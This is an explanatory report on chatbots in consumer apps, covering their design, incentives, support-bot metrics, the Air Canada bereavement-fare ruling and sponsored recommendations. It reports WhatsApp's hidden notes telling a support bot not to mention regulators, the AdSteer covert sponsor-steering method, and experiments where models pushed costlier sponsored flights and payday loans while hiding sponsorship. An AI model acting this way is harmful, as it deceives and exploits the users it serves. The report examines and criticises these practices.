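# Chatbots in consumer apps: their purposes and the risks of manipulation, data collection and emotional dependence

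## What these chatbots are for and how they are built

An embedded chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers inside an app, either as one feature or as the whole product. Users type or speak in ordinary language, and the chatbot replies the same way. Shops, banks, airlines and messaging services have these chatbots, as do companion apps, whose main product is an ongoing relationship with an AI character. The company that runs the app and instructs the chatbot is called the operator. Nearly all recent embedded chatbots run on a large language model, which is software that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to predict which words are likely to come next.

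Chatbots date back to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule that turned the user's own words into a question, so a remark about a mother might bring a request to hear more about the family. Some people still confided in it. The scripted bots of the following decades worked in much the same way, with more rules. ALICE, which Richard Wallace began in 1995, matched what people typed against tens of thousands of hand-written patterns. After Facebook opened Messenger to outside bots in 2016, businesses put up menu-driven ones that could not handle requests outside the menu. Language models removed the need to write each reply in advance. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was the first successful public product of this kind,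 according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Operators have less control over a language model than over a script because, as JCOTS points out, even the model's developers do not know in advance how it will answer.

### Service, recommendation and engagement

Operators put chatbots into apps for three main purposes. The oldest is customer service, which includes answering questions about an order or account and, increasingly, carrying out the transaction itself. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells "business agents" that do this. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) gives the example of Movida, one of Brazil's largest car rental companies, whose WhatsApp agent guides customers through vehicle choice, pricing and payment in a single conversation. A returning customer can finish in as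 few as three messages. Meta says more than a million businesses use its agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales.

A recommendation chatbot helps people choose things, usually products to buy. Meta AI, the assistant Meta offers to everyone, has a shopping mode that does this. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), users can search nearby second-hand listings on Facebook Marketplace together with new goods from across the internet, see the items on a map, and narrow the results by price, style or distance. The mode also shows ideas from creators and communities the user already follows.

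Some chatbots are meant to increase engagement, which is how much people use an app, measured by messages sent, minutes spent and days active. These chatbots give people a reason to open the app and stay in it. Meta has placed Meta AI in the search bars, group chats and posts of its apps, and Snapchat and TikTok have their own chatbots. In companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, the whole product serves this purpose because the operator sells the conversation itself.

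The categories of chatbot overlap. Meta AI helps with shopping, explains homework and chats, and a person who opens a general assistant to polish a job application may stay to talk about a divorce. JCOTS concluded that policy gains nothing from separating "AI companions" from other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, since the same technology and design features produce the risks in both. That seems right about risk, but the operator's purpose still matters because it determines what the operator measures and therefore what its staff try to increase.

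### How many people use them

The fullest recent figures for the United States come from two Pew Research Center surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025.

| Share who use chatbots (%) | Adults | Teenagers |
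|---|---|---|
| At all | 49 | 64 |
| Daily | 24 | about 30 |
| To search for information | 42 | 57 |
| For work (employed adults) or schoolwork (teenagers) | 38 | 54 |
| For fun or entertainment | 25 | 47 |
| For emotional support or advice | 10 | 12 |
| For companionship (adults) or casual conversation (teenagers) | 4 | 16 |

The adult figure was 33% in 2024, although Pew worded the question slightly differently that year. Casual conversation is a broader category than companionship, so the last row does not show that teenagers are four times as likely to have an AI companion. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 34% of adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots daily, compared with 7% of those 65 and over. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they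 get emotional support* (2026). Only a minority of people use chatbots for personal purposes, but that is still a large number of people.

ChatGPT leads by a wide margin, with 44% of adults. Meta AI has 14% and Character.ai 3%.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2025 that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. In July 2026 he said the number of people using the assistant each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it around its Muse Spark model, but he gave no new total. By October, the company's apps had 3.64 billion daily users, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a separate personal agent that Meta launched in August, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026).

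No good count exists of the people who deliberately use chatbots embedded in other apps. Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that a billion people used Meta AI each month, but eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* noted that it was unclear how many had sought out the chatbot and how many had come across it inside another feature. Surveys probably undercount users. Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and someone whose only chatbot is the help window in an airline's app may well answer no. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, more than said they use chatbots at all.

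### The path of one message

Suppose a shopper opens a retailer's app and asks its assistant for waterproof walking boots under £120. An answer appears a few seconds later. Several things happen in between, most of which the retailer controls and the shopper cannot see.

The app inserts the user's question into a longer text that begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the user normally cannot see. A retailer's prompt might give the assistant a name and a cheerful tone, limit it to the shop's own catalogue, and tell it to offer a human agent only after two failed attempts. Not all such instructions serve the shopper, who can seldom tell from a reply which ones shaped it. When a business builds its chatbot on another company's platform, the two companies share control. Meta, for example, lets large businesses define the rules for their agents on WhatsApp,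 while it supplies the infrastructure.

A language model has no memory of its own between requests, so the software has to send the earlier part of the conversation with every new message. To carry anything over to another day, the operator stores facts about the user, such as a shoe size or a pair of shoes returned last spring, and feeds them back to the model in later conversations. The operator decides what to store. Some apps show the user an editable list of these facts, while others show nothing. Users can also have some control over what carries over between topics. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) describes threads in which information from one conversation with Meta AI does not automatically affect another.

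The model's training ended before this week's stock arrived, so the software runs a search and gives the results to the model. This step is called retrieval, and it can fetch documents, products or records. Here it might find forty pairs of boots, rank them, and pass on the top five with their prices. Meta AI's shopping mode does this with Marketplace listings, web pages and public posts. Retrieval can also use private material. Meta has tested "side chats", in which a member of a group chat taps an icon and gets a private answer based on the group's discussion. The operator chooses the sources and the ranking rule, and the shopper does not see the thirty-five pairs that were left out, so the operator can easily let commercial interests influence the selection. If the retailer ranks its own brand first, the advice will be biased toward that brand even if the model describes all five pairs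 accurately.

The model then produces an answer one fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from all the text before it. After the initial training on text, the developer, often a different company from the operator, trained the model further to shape how it responds. Training can also aim at longer or more frequent conversations. Because the predictions involve chance, the same question can get different answers. The shopper sees none of this stage, and the people in charge don't see all of it. JCOTS says it is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish how a model arrived at a particular output.

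Separate filters, often smaller models, usually scan both the user's message and the chatbot's reply for material the operator or developer has ruled out, such as threats, sexual content or signs of self-harm. If a filter finds a match, it can block the reply, replace it with fixed text such as a helpline number, or hand the conversation to a person. From the outside, a refusal caused by a filter looks the same as one caused by the system prompt or the model's training.

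The reply then appears in a format the operator designed, perhaps with pictures of the boots and a button to buy them. The operator also decides how much the chatbot resembles a human contact, which matters because people readily respond to conversational machines as if they were people. In the test version of WhatsApp that WABetaInfo examined in November 2026, users could choose a name and profile photo for a chat with Meta AI. The chat then appeared in the chat list with a preview, like any other conversation, and a small logo over the photo marked it as AI.

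Last, the operator logs the question, the reply, often the retrieved items, and whether the shopper tapped the button. Operators use these logs to find errors and improve the model, and some use them for advertising. Businesses want them for market research, and Meta is building tools that summarise an agent's conversations and report what customers have been asking for. The chat history that users see is separate from the operator's log. WhatsApp users can delete a chat with Meta AI, but that doesn't prove that Meta's copy is gone. Meta also offers an incognito mode for conversations that Zuckerberg says "even Meta can't see".

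### Who pays, and for what

Of the $60.8 billion in revenue that Meta reported for April to June 2026, $59.4 billion came from advertising in its apps. The apps' other revenue, which includes paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions, reached $1 billion in a quarter for the first time. A free assistant must therefore contribute to revenue mainly indirectly. Susan Li, the finance chief, told investors that revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how effectively Meta makes money from that engagement. An assistant that brings people back gives Meta more chances to show them advertisements. In May 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta AI already has 1 billion active users*, Meta intended to enlarge the assistant's audience first and later seek direct income from paid recommendations or a subscription for users who want more computing power. Meta has since launched a subscription, Meta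 One, that includes additional AI features.

Companion apps depend more on subscriptions and on in-app purchases, such as outfits for the character. Their income depends on retention, the share of users who return after a given time, and this can put the operator's interests sharply at odds with the user's. A lonely person may do best by needing the app less as friendships recover, but the operator then loses a subscriber. A flat monthly fee gives the operator some reason to keep people subscribed without encouraging very long conversations, because ten hours of talk brings in no more money than ten minutes and costs far more in computing. That reason is weaker if the heaviest users are also the most likely to renew.

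When a chatbot recommends products, the companies involved make money from the sale. A retailer earns its margin, an intermediary may take a commission, and an advertiser may pay for a sponsored recommendation, which appears or ranks higher because of the payment. Showing the more profitable of two pairs of boots first does no harm if both would suit the shopper equally well, but it becomes a problem if the other pair would suit them better. Bad advice leads to returns and lost customers, but only when buyers can recognise it. A buyer will notice within a week that boots leak, but may never discover that an insurance policy is unsuitable.

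Service chatbots save businesses money, mainly on staff. Meta charges businesses for its agents by subscription or by volume, and Zuckerberg expects to move towards a model in which they pay only when Meta achieves results for them. Movida reported that over one month its daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier and that the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. The bookings figure has no comparison group and may include customers who would otherwise have booked on the website or by telephone. The 85% figure shows the saving, but it depends on what Movida counts as resolved, which could include conversations where the customer gave up.

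## Customer service: answers, errors and withheld options

Companies judge their support bots, the embedded chatbots that deal with customers' problems, largely by the share of conversations that end without human help, such as Movida's 85%. That share can hide different things, depending on what the bot does with a request.

### From complaint to answer

When a customer reports that a parcel marked as delivered hasn't arrived, the software first assigns the message to one of the operator's categories, such as missing parcel, refund or login trouble. Either a small model or the main language model does this. The category can determine which documents the bot searches, what it may do and how soon it brings in a person. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the later steps can still work normally. For example, someone who wants to close an account after losing a phone may be put under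 "login trouble" and get a correct explanation of how to log in.

The chatbot then retrieves the relevant help page, which is often public, and the customer's own records. Its answer can still be wrong if the model merges two rules, drops a condition or accurately summarizes an outdated page.

When a bot can also act on an account, the model normally produces a structured request, such as one to refund a particular order in full. Ordinary software checks the request against the operator's rules before carrying it out. A shop's rules might let the bot refund up to £50 to a logged-in customer and send anything larger to staff.

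The bot passes the customer to a person under conditions the operator sets, for example when the customer asks for a human, the bot has failed twice, or the subject is one reserved for staff, such as fraud. If the bot also sends the transcript, the customer doesn't have to start again. Every handover takes paid staff time, so the operator has a financial reason to make these conditions strict.

### When giving up counts as success

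Operators often set a target for the share of cases a support bot closes without staff. Imagine a bot that receives 1,000 cases a week. It solves 600 and passes 300 to staff, and the other 100 customers give up. Abandoned cases count as closed, so the rate is 70%. The operator then puts two more questions before the button for reaching a person, and 120 of the 300 customers who would have reached staff give up instead. The rate rises to 82%, although the bot still solves 600 cases and the number of customers who leave without help has risen from 100 to 220.

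Unless the operator also measures what happened to customers, a manager who tries several chatbot designs and keeps the one with the highest rate of closed cases will tend to pick designs that wear people down, even without intending to. The operator could count how many customers contact the company again within a week, or check whether refunds went out. Repeat contacts are a better measure than closed cases, but they also fall when people give up. Satisfaction surveys miss many of the same people, since someone who abandons a chat in annoyance may not stay to rate it.

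The way operators pay for bots can add to the problem. Zuckerberg expects that businesses will eventually pay Meta only when its agents achieve results. Meta would then gain from defining "result" loosely. A business would have reason to object to paying for sales that never happened, but less reason to object if the "result" was that a customer stopped complaining.

### Klarna's figures

The best-known claims for a support bot come from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. Its assistant runs on OpenAI's models, answers in more than 35 languages and handles refunds and returns. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional account of the project, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries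 fell by 25%, satisfaction scores matched those of human agents, and the companies expected the assistant to improve Klarna's profit by $40 million in 2024.

These are the companies' own numbers, and the account gives no method for any of them. The 2.3 million figure is a count of conversations, and the account doesn't give the number that ended in a solution. Equal satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because bots usually handle the simple cases and leave the difficult ones to staff.

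The time saving doesn't show that the bot works through a problem five times faster than a person. If a full-time agent works about 160 hours a month, 700 agents can spend roughly three minutes on each of 2.3 million conversations. The earlier figure of 11 minutes therefore probably included waiting, or agents were handling several chats at once. A shorter wait is still a real benefit to customers, and perhaps the most believable one on the list.

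There is much less independent evidence on how often support bots solve problems or how satisfied customers are afterwards. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried Klarna's bot in 2024 and called it "underwhelming". It recited Klarna's documents exactly and quickly passed Orosz to a human. Orosz praised it for not inventing anything and described it as basically a filter in front of customer support. One person's test cannot establish a resolution rate, but Orosz's account describes a cautious design. Such a bot would make few errors and do customers little harm, but it would also solve fewer problems than the headline figures suggest.

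Ivanova also cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. The survey covers AI projects of every kind and measures the company's return, so it is weak evidence of whether customers got help.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a human. His admission is somewhat credible because it contradicted years of Klarna's own publicity. But he gave no figures for the decline, and Klarna had been outsourcing more work as well as automating it, so the chatbot may not be the only cause.

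Many headlines overstated this as a retreat from AI. Klarna began its new recruitment with two agents, who worked remotely and chose their own hours, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the Bloomberg interview. Klarna hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it still used through contractors. A spokesperson told Ivanova the company remained "very much still AI-first". Later that month Siemiatkowski clarified the remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, interpreted them as its headline suggests. ITPro likewise reported that the change would not bring mass rehiring.

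By early 2026 Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's investor research, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sacra also describes a plan to keep human agents for complicated cases and premium members, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of a human for anyone who wants one. In November 2026 the company opened a waiting list for a broader assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) presents it as a way for customers to hand over returns, purchases and bookings. A bot that handles these tasks can save a customer more effort than one that only repeats help pages, but its mistakes can also do more harm.

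### Who answers for a false statement

Some errors are obvious. McDonald's spent three years on an automated drive-through system whose errors included giving one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Plausible errors do more damage because customers act on them.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that anyone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the discount within the week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot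 had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

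The link did not free Air Canada from liability either. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a company's website over another, or check one against the other. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal's decision does not establish how the false answer came about. Ivanova writes that the chatbot "made up" the refund policy, and many people remember the case that way, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the exchange took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer may have been a sentence that an employee wrote and nobody corrected, but its origin did not affect who had to pay.

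The ruling has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision but is a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether clear terms could have protected the airline. In Germany, *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a ruling against Google by the regional court in Aachen for the similar principle that a bot's answer is legally the company's own statement.

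Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A customer who doesn't save the reply may be unable to get the same answer again, while the operator has the log. The dispute lasted 15 months, over a sum that many people would not have pursued.

### WhatsApp's hidden notes

Liability for false statements gives an operator a reason to restrict what its bot may say. Outsiders rarely see such restrictions, but in October 2026 Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data and old posts, found some in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, in text that browsers never displayed. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), reports that the company read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. The label in the code included "LLM", for large language model. Such notes can reach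 the model along with a help page and act as an addition to the system prompt.

Most of the bot's instructions were harmless, but two were more serious. The harmless ones cleared up words that people confuse, or explained that refunds for a paid plan go through the app store. One told the bot not to suggest that a user enter a false age.

The first concerned people who want to delete an account but have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app on the main phone, with the number still working. The visible help page explains that WhatsApp will delete a deactivated account after 30 days and will generally delete an inactive one after 120 days (365 in the United States). The hidden note instructed the bot to repeat these periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also barred the bot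 from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user try another phone with an active number.

The second note, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on, the bot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, comment on the company's liability, or refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". Instead, it was to recommend a qualified legal professional.

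Redact has a commercial interest in alarm about data deletion, but there is other evidence for the notes. The text appears in the Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from 9 October but not in its copy from 18 October. WhatsApp also confirmed to WIRED, which reported the story on 19 October, that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot. It blamed a bug, since fixed, for their appearance in the pages. Its spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, said the company wanted its support bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". Cornelißen reports that the blocks disappeared after WIRED's inquiry.

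Breckman's explanation accounts for the second note fairly well. A bot that interprets the GDPR for someone threatening to sue could easily get it wrong, and after *Moffatt* the company might be liable for the mistake. But forbidding the bot to mention a law that the user has just named goes further than forbidding it to interpret that law.

The explanation doesn't fit the deletion note well, because that note applies to lost phones, not legal disputes. As Cornelißen points out, telling someone that a regulator exists is not legal advice. WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and describes the right to complain to it. The other two bans may have an ordinary purpose. For instance, if support staff never delete accounts by hand, the bot should not promise that they will. But the privacy policy also gives users a right to request erasure, which a locked-out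 customer would want to know about.

Nobody outside the company knows what effect the notes had. Redact read the instructions but did not test the bot's answers (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages*, 2026). Language models don't follow every instruction, and other parts of the system prompt may have contradicted these. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, asks how long the notes were live and who read them. Redact first saw them on 8 October, but their starting date is unknown. Redact found that the server also sent them to Google's and Bing's crawlers, so other companies' systems could have picked them up.

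If the only fault was that the public could see the notes, removing them from the pages does not mean that WhatsApp has withdrawn the instructions. Redact found no similar notes on 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages, but that search would not have found instructions stored elsewhere.

### Error, omission and manipulation

Air Canada's chatbot gave false information in error, and nothing in the decision suggests that the airline wanted it to. The answer may have helped to sell two tickets, but it also promised a refund the airline did not intend to pay. It would have been deception if Air Canada had knowingly left the answer in place because it sold tickets.

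If WhatsApp's bot followed the deletion note, it gave accurate waiting periods but left out an option, so the customer would have had no false statement to screenshot. Omissions are often innocent, since any useful answer leaves out a great deal, and a bot may leave out the regulator simply because no help page mentions it. But WhatsApp knew of this option, had published it in its privacy policy, and instructed the bot to leave it out when the customer had few others.

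Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons they could assess. Another note, about users who had lost their number, comes closest to this. The Hacker News reports that WhatsApp's instructions described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for such a user. A European customer who heard from the bot that nothing else was possible would have been deceived about their rights and might have stopped looking for other options. WhatsApp would have gained, since a customer who agrees to wait does not complain to a regulator and may well count as a closed case. The instructions are good evidence that the company planned to withhold an option, but without the bot's actual replies they do not prove that it manipulated anyone.

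Customers cannot tell from the chat whether a bot left out an option because its search was poor or because it was instructed to. Where customers have a legal right to information, Cornelißen proposes that operators give the bot a fixed answer approved by lawyers instead of banning the topic. A locked-out user in Europe would then get the waiting periods, the way to request erasure and the name of the regulator, but the bot would still offer no opinion on who would win in court.

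## Recommendations and advertising inside the conversation

A shop biases its assistant's advice when it ranks its own products first, and it can sell top placement to other brands. Payment can also affect how the assistant describes products.

### From a request to a short list

Suppose someone asks for a light novel for a long flight, nothing too sad, under $8. The software can use the price as a strict filter, but "nothing too sad" matches no keyword in a catalogue. Many systems handle this with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built an assistant of this kind for an experiment with 5,495 e-books (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). They combined each book's title, author, genres and description into one text and turned it into an embedding. The software then turned each query into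 an embedding and ranked the books by how close their embeddings were to it.

A chatbot's operator can reorder the products that most closely match a shopper's request, for example by profit margin, before the language model describes the top few. An ordinary search engine usually shows the descriptions that sellers wrote, but a chatbot can write each shopper a new reason to buy a product or to hesitate.

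### Where payment can enter

The most visible form of paid promotion is a labelled advertisement beside the answer. Users can recognise it if they notice the label, and the answer can remain unchanged.

An operator can also sell places in the ranking of products the chatbot retrieves, as Amazon and Google Shopping do in their ordinary search results. A shopper who repeats the search in another shop and gets different results might suspect paid placement, but stock or pricing could also explain the difference.

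A system prompt that favours a sponsor can leave signs in the reply, such as a warm paragraph about one product and a single line about each of the others. One such chat doesn't prove bias, since the favoured product may be better. Researchers can measure the bias if they can repeat the same request hundreds of times with different sponsors.

The method that is hardest to detect alters the model's choice of words as it writes. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. At each step, a language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability. The system multiplies the probability of fragments that belong to a sponsor's brand name by e^b, where b is the strength of the push, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If b were 1 and only one fragment were boosted, a probability of 10% would rise to about 23%.

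AdSteer first uses short phrases to match the user's question to advertisers. For example, a question about improving analytical writing would match ProWritingAid, a grammar checker. When the model begins a sponsor's name unprompted, the software raises the probability of the word fragments that would complete it. A small trained network sets the size of this increase and lets it fade. The network's training rewards sponsored mentions and words that were likely under the original model, and penalises departures from that model's normal output, so in effect the system learns to insert names where they look natural.

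AdSteer is a research design that Lin and colleagues present as a way to fund free or cheap access. A shopper could not recognise its effect in a single answer. Even someone who read the system prompt would not find the bias, because it is in the software that picks the words. To detect it, an auditor would need access to that software, or a great many answers produced with and without the sponsor.

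### What ChatGPT, Amazon and Meta do

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements do not influence answers and are always labelled and visually separate from the reply. Adults on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription, see them. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. At launch, OpenAI showed no advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or in conversations on sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no chats.

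The published description of ChatGPT's advertising software is consistent with the promise about answers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one system selects the ads and another writes the replies, so a fault in one does not delay the other. The advertising software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, retrieves possible matches, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and propose candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the process also includes an auction. Advertisers cannot see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

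The promise covers the answer but still allows persuasion in the advertisement. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* allow its software to rewrite an advertiser's material and tailor it to the user's conversation as it happens. Automatic changes to advertisements are now on unless the advertiser turns them off, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (2026). OpenAI's *Ad policies* forbid advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to confuse users.

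Users have to trust that the answers are independent of advertising. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that nobody outside the company can check whether training has subtly tilted answers towards a product. OpenAI reported in March that its measures of consumer trust had not fallen and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Neither result would reveal bias in the answers, because people who don't notice it have no reason to lose trust.

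OpenAI's promise does not bind other companies. Amazon's assistant, launched as Rufus in 2024, works inside a shop that sells prominent positions in its search results. If the assistant draws on a ranking that includes those positions, payment will affect its short list even if nobody has instructed the model to favour a seller. Meta AI's shopping mode includes posts by creators, who often take money to promote products, and Meta has considered charging for recommendations. Shoppers cannot assume that either company keeps payment out of its assistant's answers. A useful promise would cover product rankings and the system prompt as well as visible advertisements.

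### The sponsored flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested what models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor. They gave 23 models the role of booking assistant on a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to prioritise those airlines but did not order it to. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model could choose between two flights, of which the sponsored one was nearly twice as expensive. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

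Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

The user's apparent wealth made a difference. On average the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and to 49% of the others. To separate the influences at work, Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' choices:

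log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the operator's income. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. This suits a model that tends to follow the operator's suggestion, moderated by what the user seems able to afford, better than one that carefully pursues the operator's profit. A chatbot that remembers a user's job and past purchases would have more information for judging what that person can afford.

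In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the settings, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's replies. But among replies that raised the sponsored flight, an average of 65% failed to make the sponsorship clear and 21% concealed the price.

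The most worrying result concerned payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote such lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave the model a good reason not to recommend them. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, but every other model in this test did so in at least 60%.

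These experiments show what an operator could get a model to do, but not whether any travel site has given such an instruction. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Most of the tested models became more favourable to the user when the system prompt told them to serve only the customer, so an operator that wants honest recommendations can usually improve them this way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with that instruction. An operator therefore has to test the instruction on the model it uses, because it can backfire.

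### A request that removes most of the bias

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly downloadable models and two older OpenAI models from the original list. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53.0%.

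The replication confirms the general effect but also shows that the exact figures depend heavily on the grader. Both teams used a language model to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the open models' replies to three graders, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%. The graders disagreed even more about whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship, so the concealment figures are less reliable than the recommendation figures.

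The user's wealth again affected recommendations, very strongly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500 and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than seven percentage points.

Maier and colleagues then added one of four short requests, none longer than thirty tokens (about twenty words), to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

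| What the user adds | Ten open models (%) | Two OpenAI models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule without a table brought the open models down to 2.4%. A clear criterion seems to account for most of the improvement. Price is an obvious criterion for two similar flights, but someone buying a mattress or an insurance policy has to decide what matters before asking. A table still helps by showing users the rejected options, so they can overrule the recommendation.

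These requests have limits. In the experiment, the model was always given both flights. If an operator's ranking has already removed the cheap one, a neutral table will compare only what is left, and the user will have to search elsewhere to find the missing flight. The system prompt was also mild, and the requests might work less well against a firmer one. Maier and colleagues tested them only on flights. They expect price-comparison sites to limit overcharging in the long run, but accept that neither these sites nor better-informed users will protect a person in financial distress. In their version of the payday-loan test, the ten open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

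### What people notice and what they choose

A shopper will add a protective request only if advertising seems likely. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang et al., 2024) tested whether people notice advertising in a chatbot's replies. In the study, 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots, which showed no advertisements, undisclosed ones or labelled ones. Participants did not know that the experiment concerned advertising. The researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice if a chatbot slipped advertisements into its replies (*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, AIhub, 2026). The version of their article in The Media Online adds that the replies with advertisements seemed "more friendly". Instructing a model to advertise lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so a drop in quality would not have warned anyone either.

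The study's sample was fairly small for three groups. In slides on the website of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, a discussant named Holtz warned that the study might have found no effect in some cases because it lacked statistical power. Holtz also asked whether sponsored results in an ordinary search engine would have produced the same findings.

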